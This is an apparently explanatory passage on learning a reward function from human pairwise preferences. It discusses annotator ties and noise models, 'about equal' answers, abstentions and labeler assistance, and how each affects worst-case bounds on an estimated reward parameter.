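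People sometimes disagree mainly about whether a difference is worth reporting. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six annotators compared 120 pairs of answers, and the study kept the labels of five. In 63% of the disagreements among those five, one annotator called a tie and the other preferred one of the answers. When two annotators both stated a preference, they agreed well.

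### Effects of the remedies on worst-case bounds

A tester can ask only questions that people answer reliably. This keeps wrong answers from ruling out the true reward function, but the bound stops falling once only hard questions could separate the remaining candidates. Suppose people are reliable whenever two routes differ by at least 2 points. Such questions can locate k only to within about 1 point when they involve two minutes on ice, but to within 0.1 when they involve twenty. A larger contrast can therefore make a question both easier and more informative, if people can judge twenty minutes on ice as well as two.

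Another option is to model each annotator's noise. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the learner knows each annotator's β and chooses whom to ask. It proves that the learner's estimate converges to the true reward weights as the number of random questions goes to infinity, provided that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model. Less reliable annotators can be more informative, because the frequency of their mistakes shows how close two options are in reward.

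Under this model, no finite set of answers rules out a candidate with certainty, so the worst-case bound holds only with some probability. The bound also depends on β. If the learner assumes β = 2 when the true value is 1, it infers reward differences half as large as the real ones, and may give them too little weight against a known task reward. Fitting a separate β for each person does not correct a bias that everyone shares.

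People can also decline to choose. *DAPPER* (2025) reports that people called about 60% of very similar pairs indistinguishable, but were right more than 80% of the time when they chose. Bıyık and colleagues add an "about equal" answer to the choice model. With their setting and a true difference of 1 point, the model predicts that 38% of answers are "about equal" and 12% are wrong, compared with 27% when people have to choose.

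An abstention can even tighten the bound. If people abstain only when two routes differ by less than 2 points, an abstention when crossing the frozen bridge saves six minutes implies that k is between −4 and −2. But if they abstain because they do not understand the ice, the true k may lie outside that range. Discarding abstentions, as Mu and colleagues do in reward learning, is safer and leaves the bound unchanged.

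Testers can also help people answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments that used extra information, training and different question wording to try to bring people's answers closer to the learner's model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a language model guided by human labels and similar past examples agreed with a trusted set of human labels more often than unaided people or an unaided model did.

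Giving people an assistant lowers the worst-case bound only if it reduces their errors on the selected questions. If everyone relies on the same assistant, they share its mistakes, and asking the questions again cannot remove them. The tester then needs an upper bound on the assistant's own errors on those questions, which agreement with existing labels does not provide.
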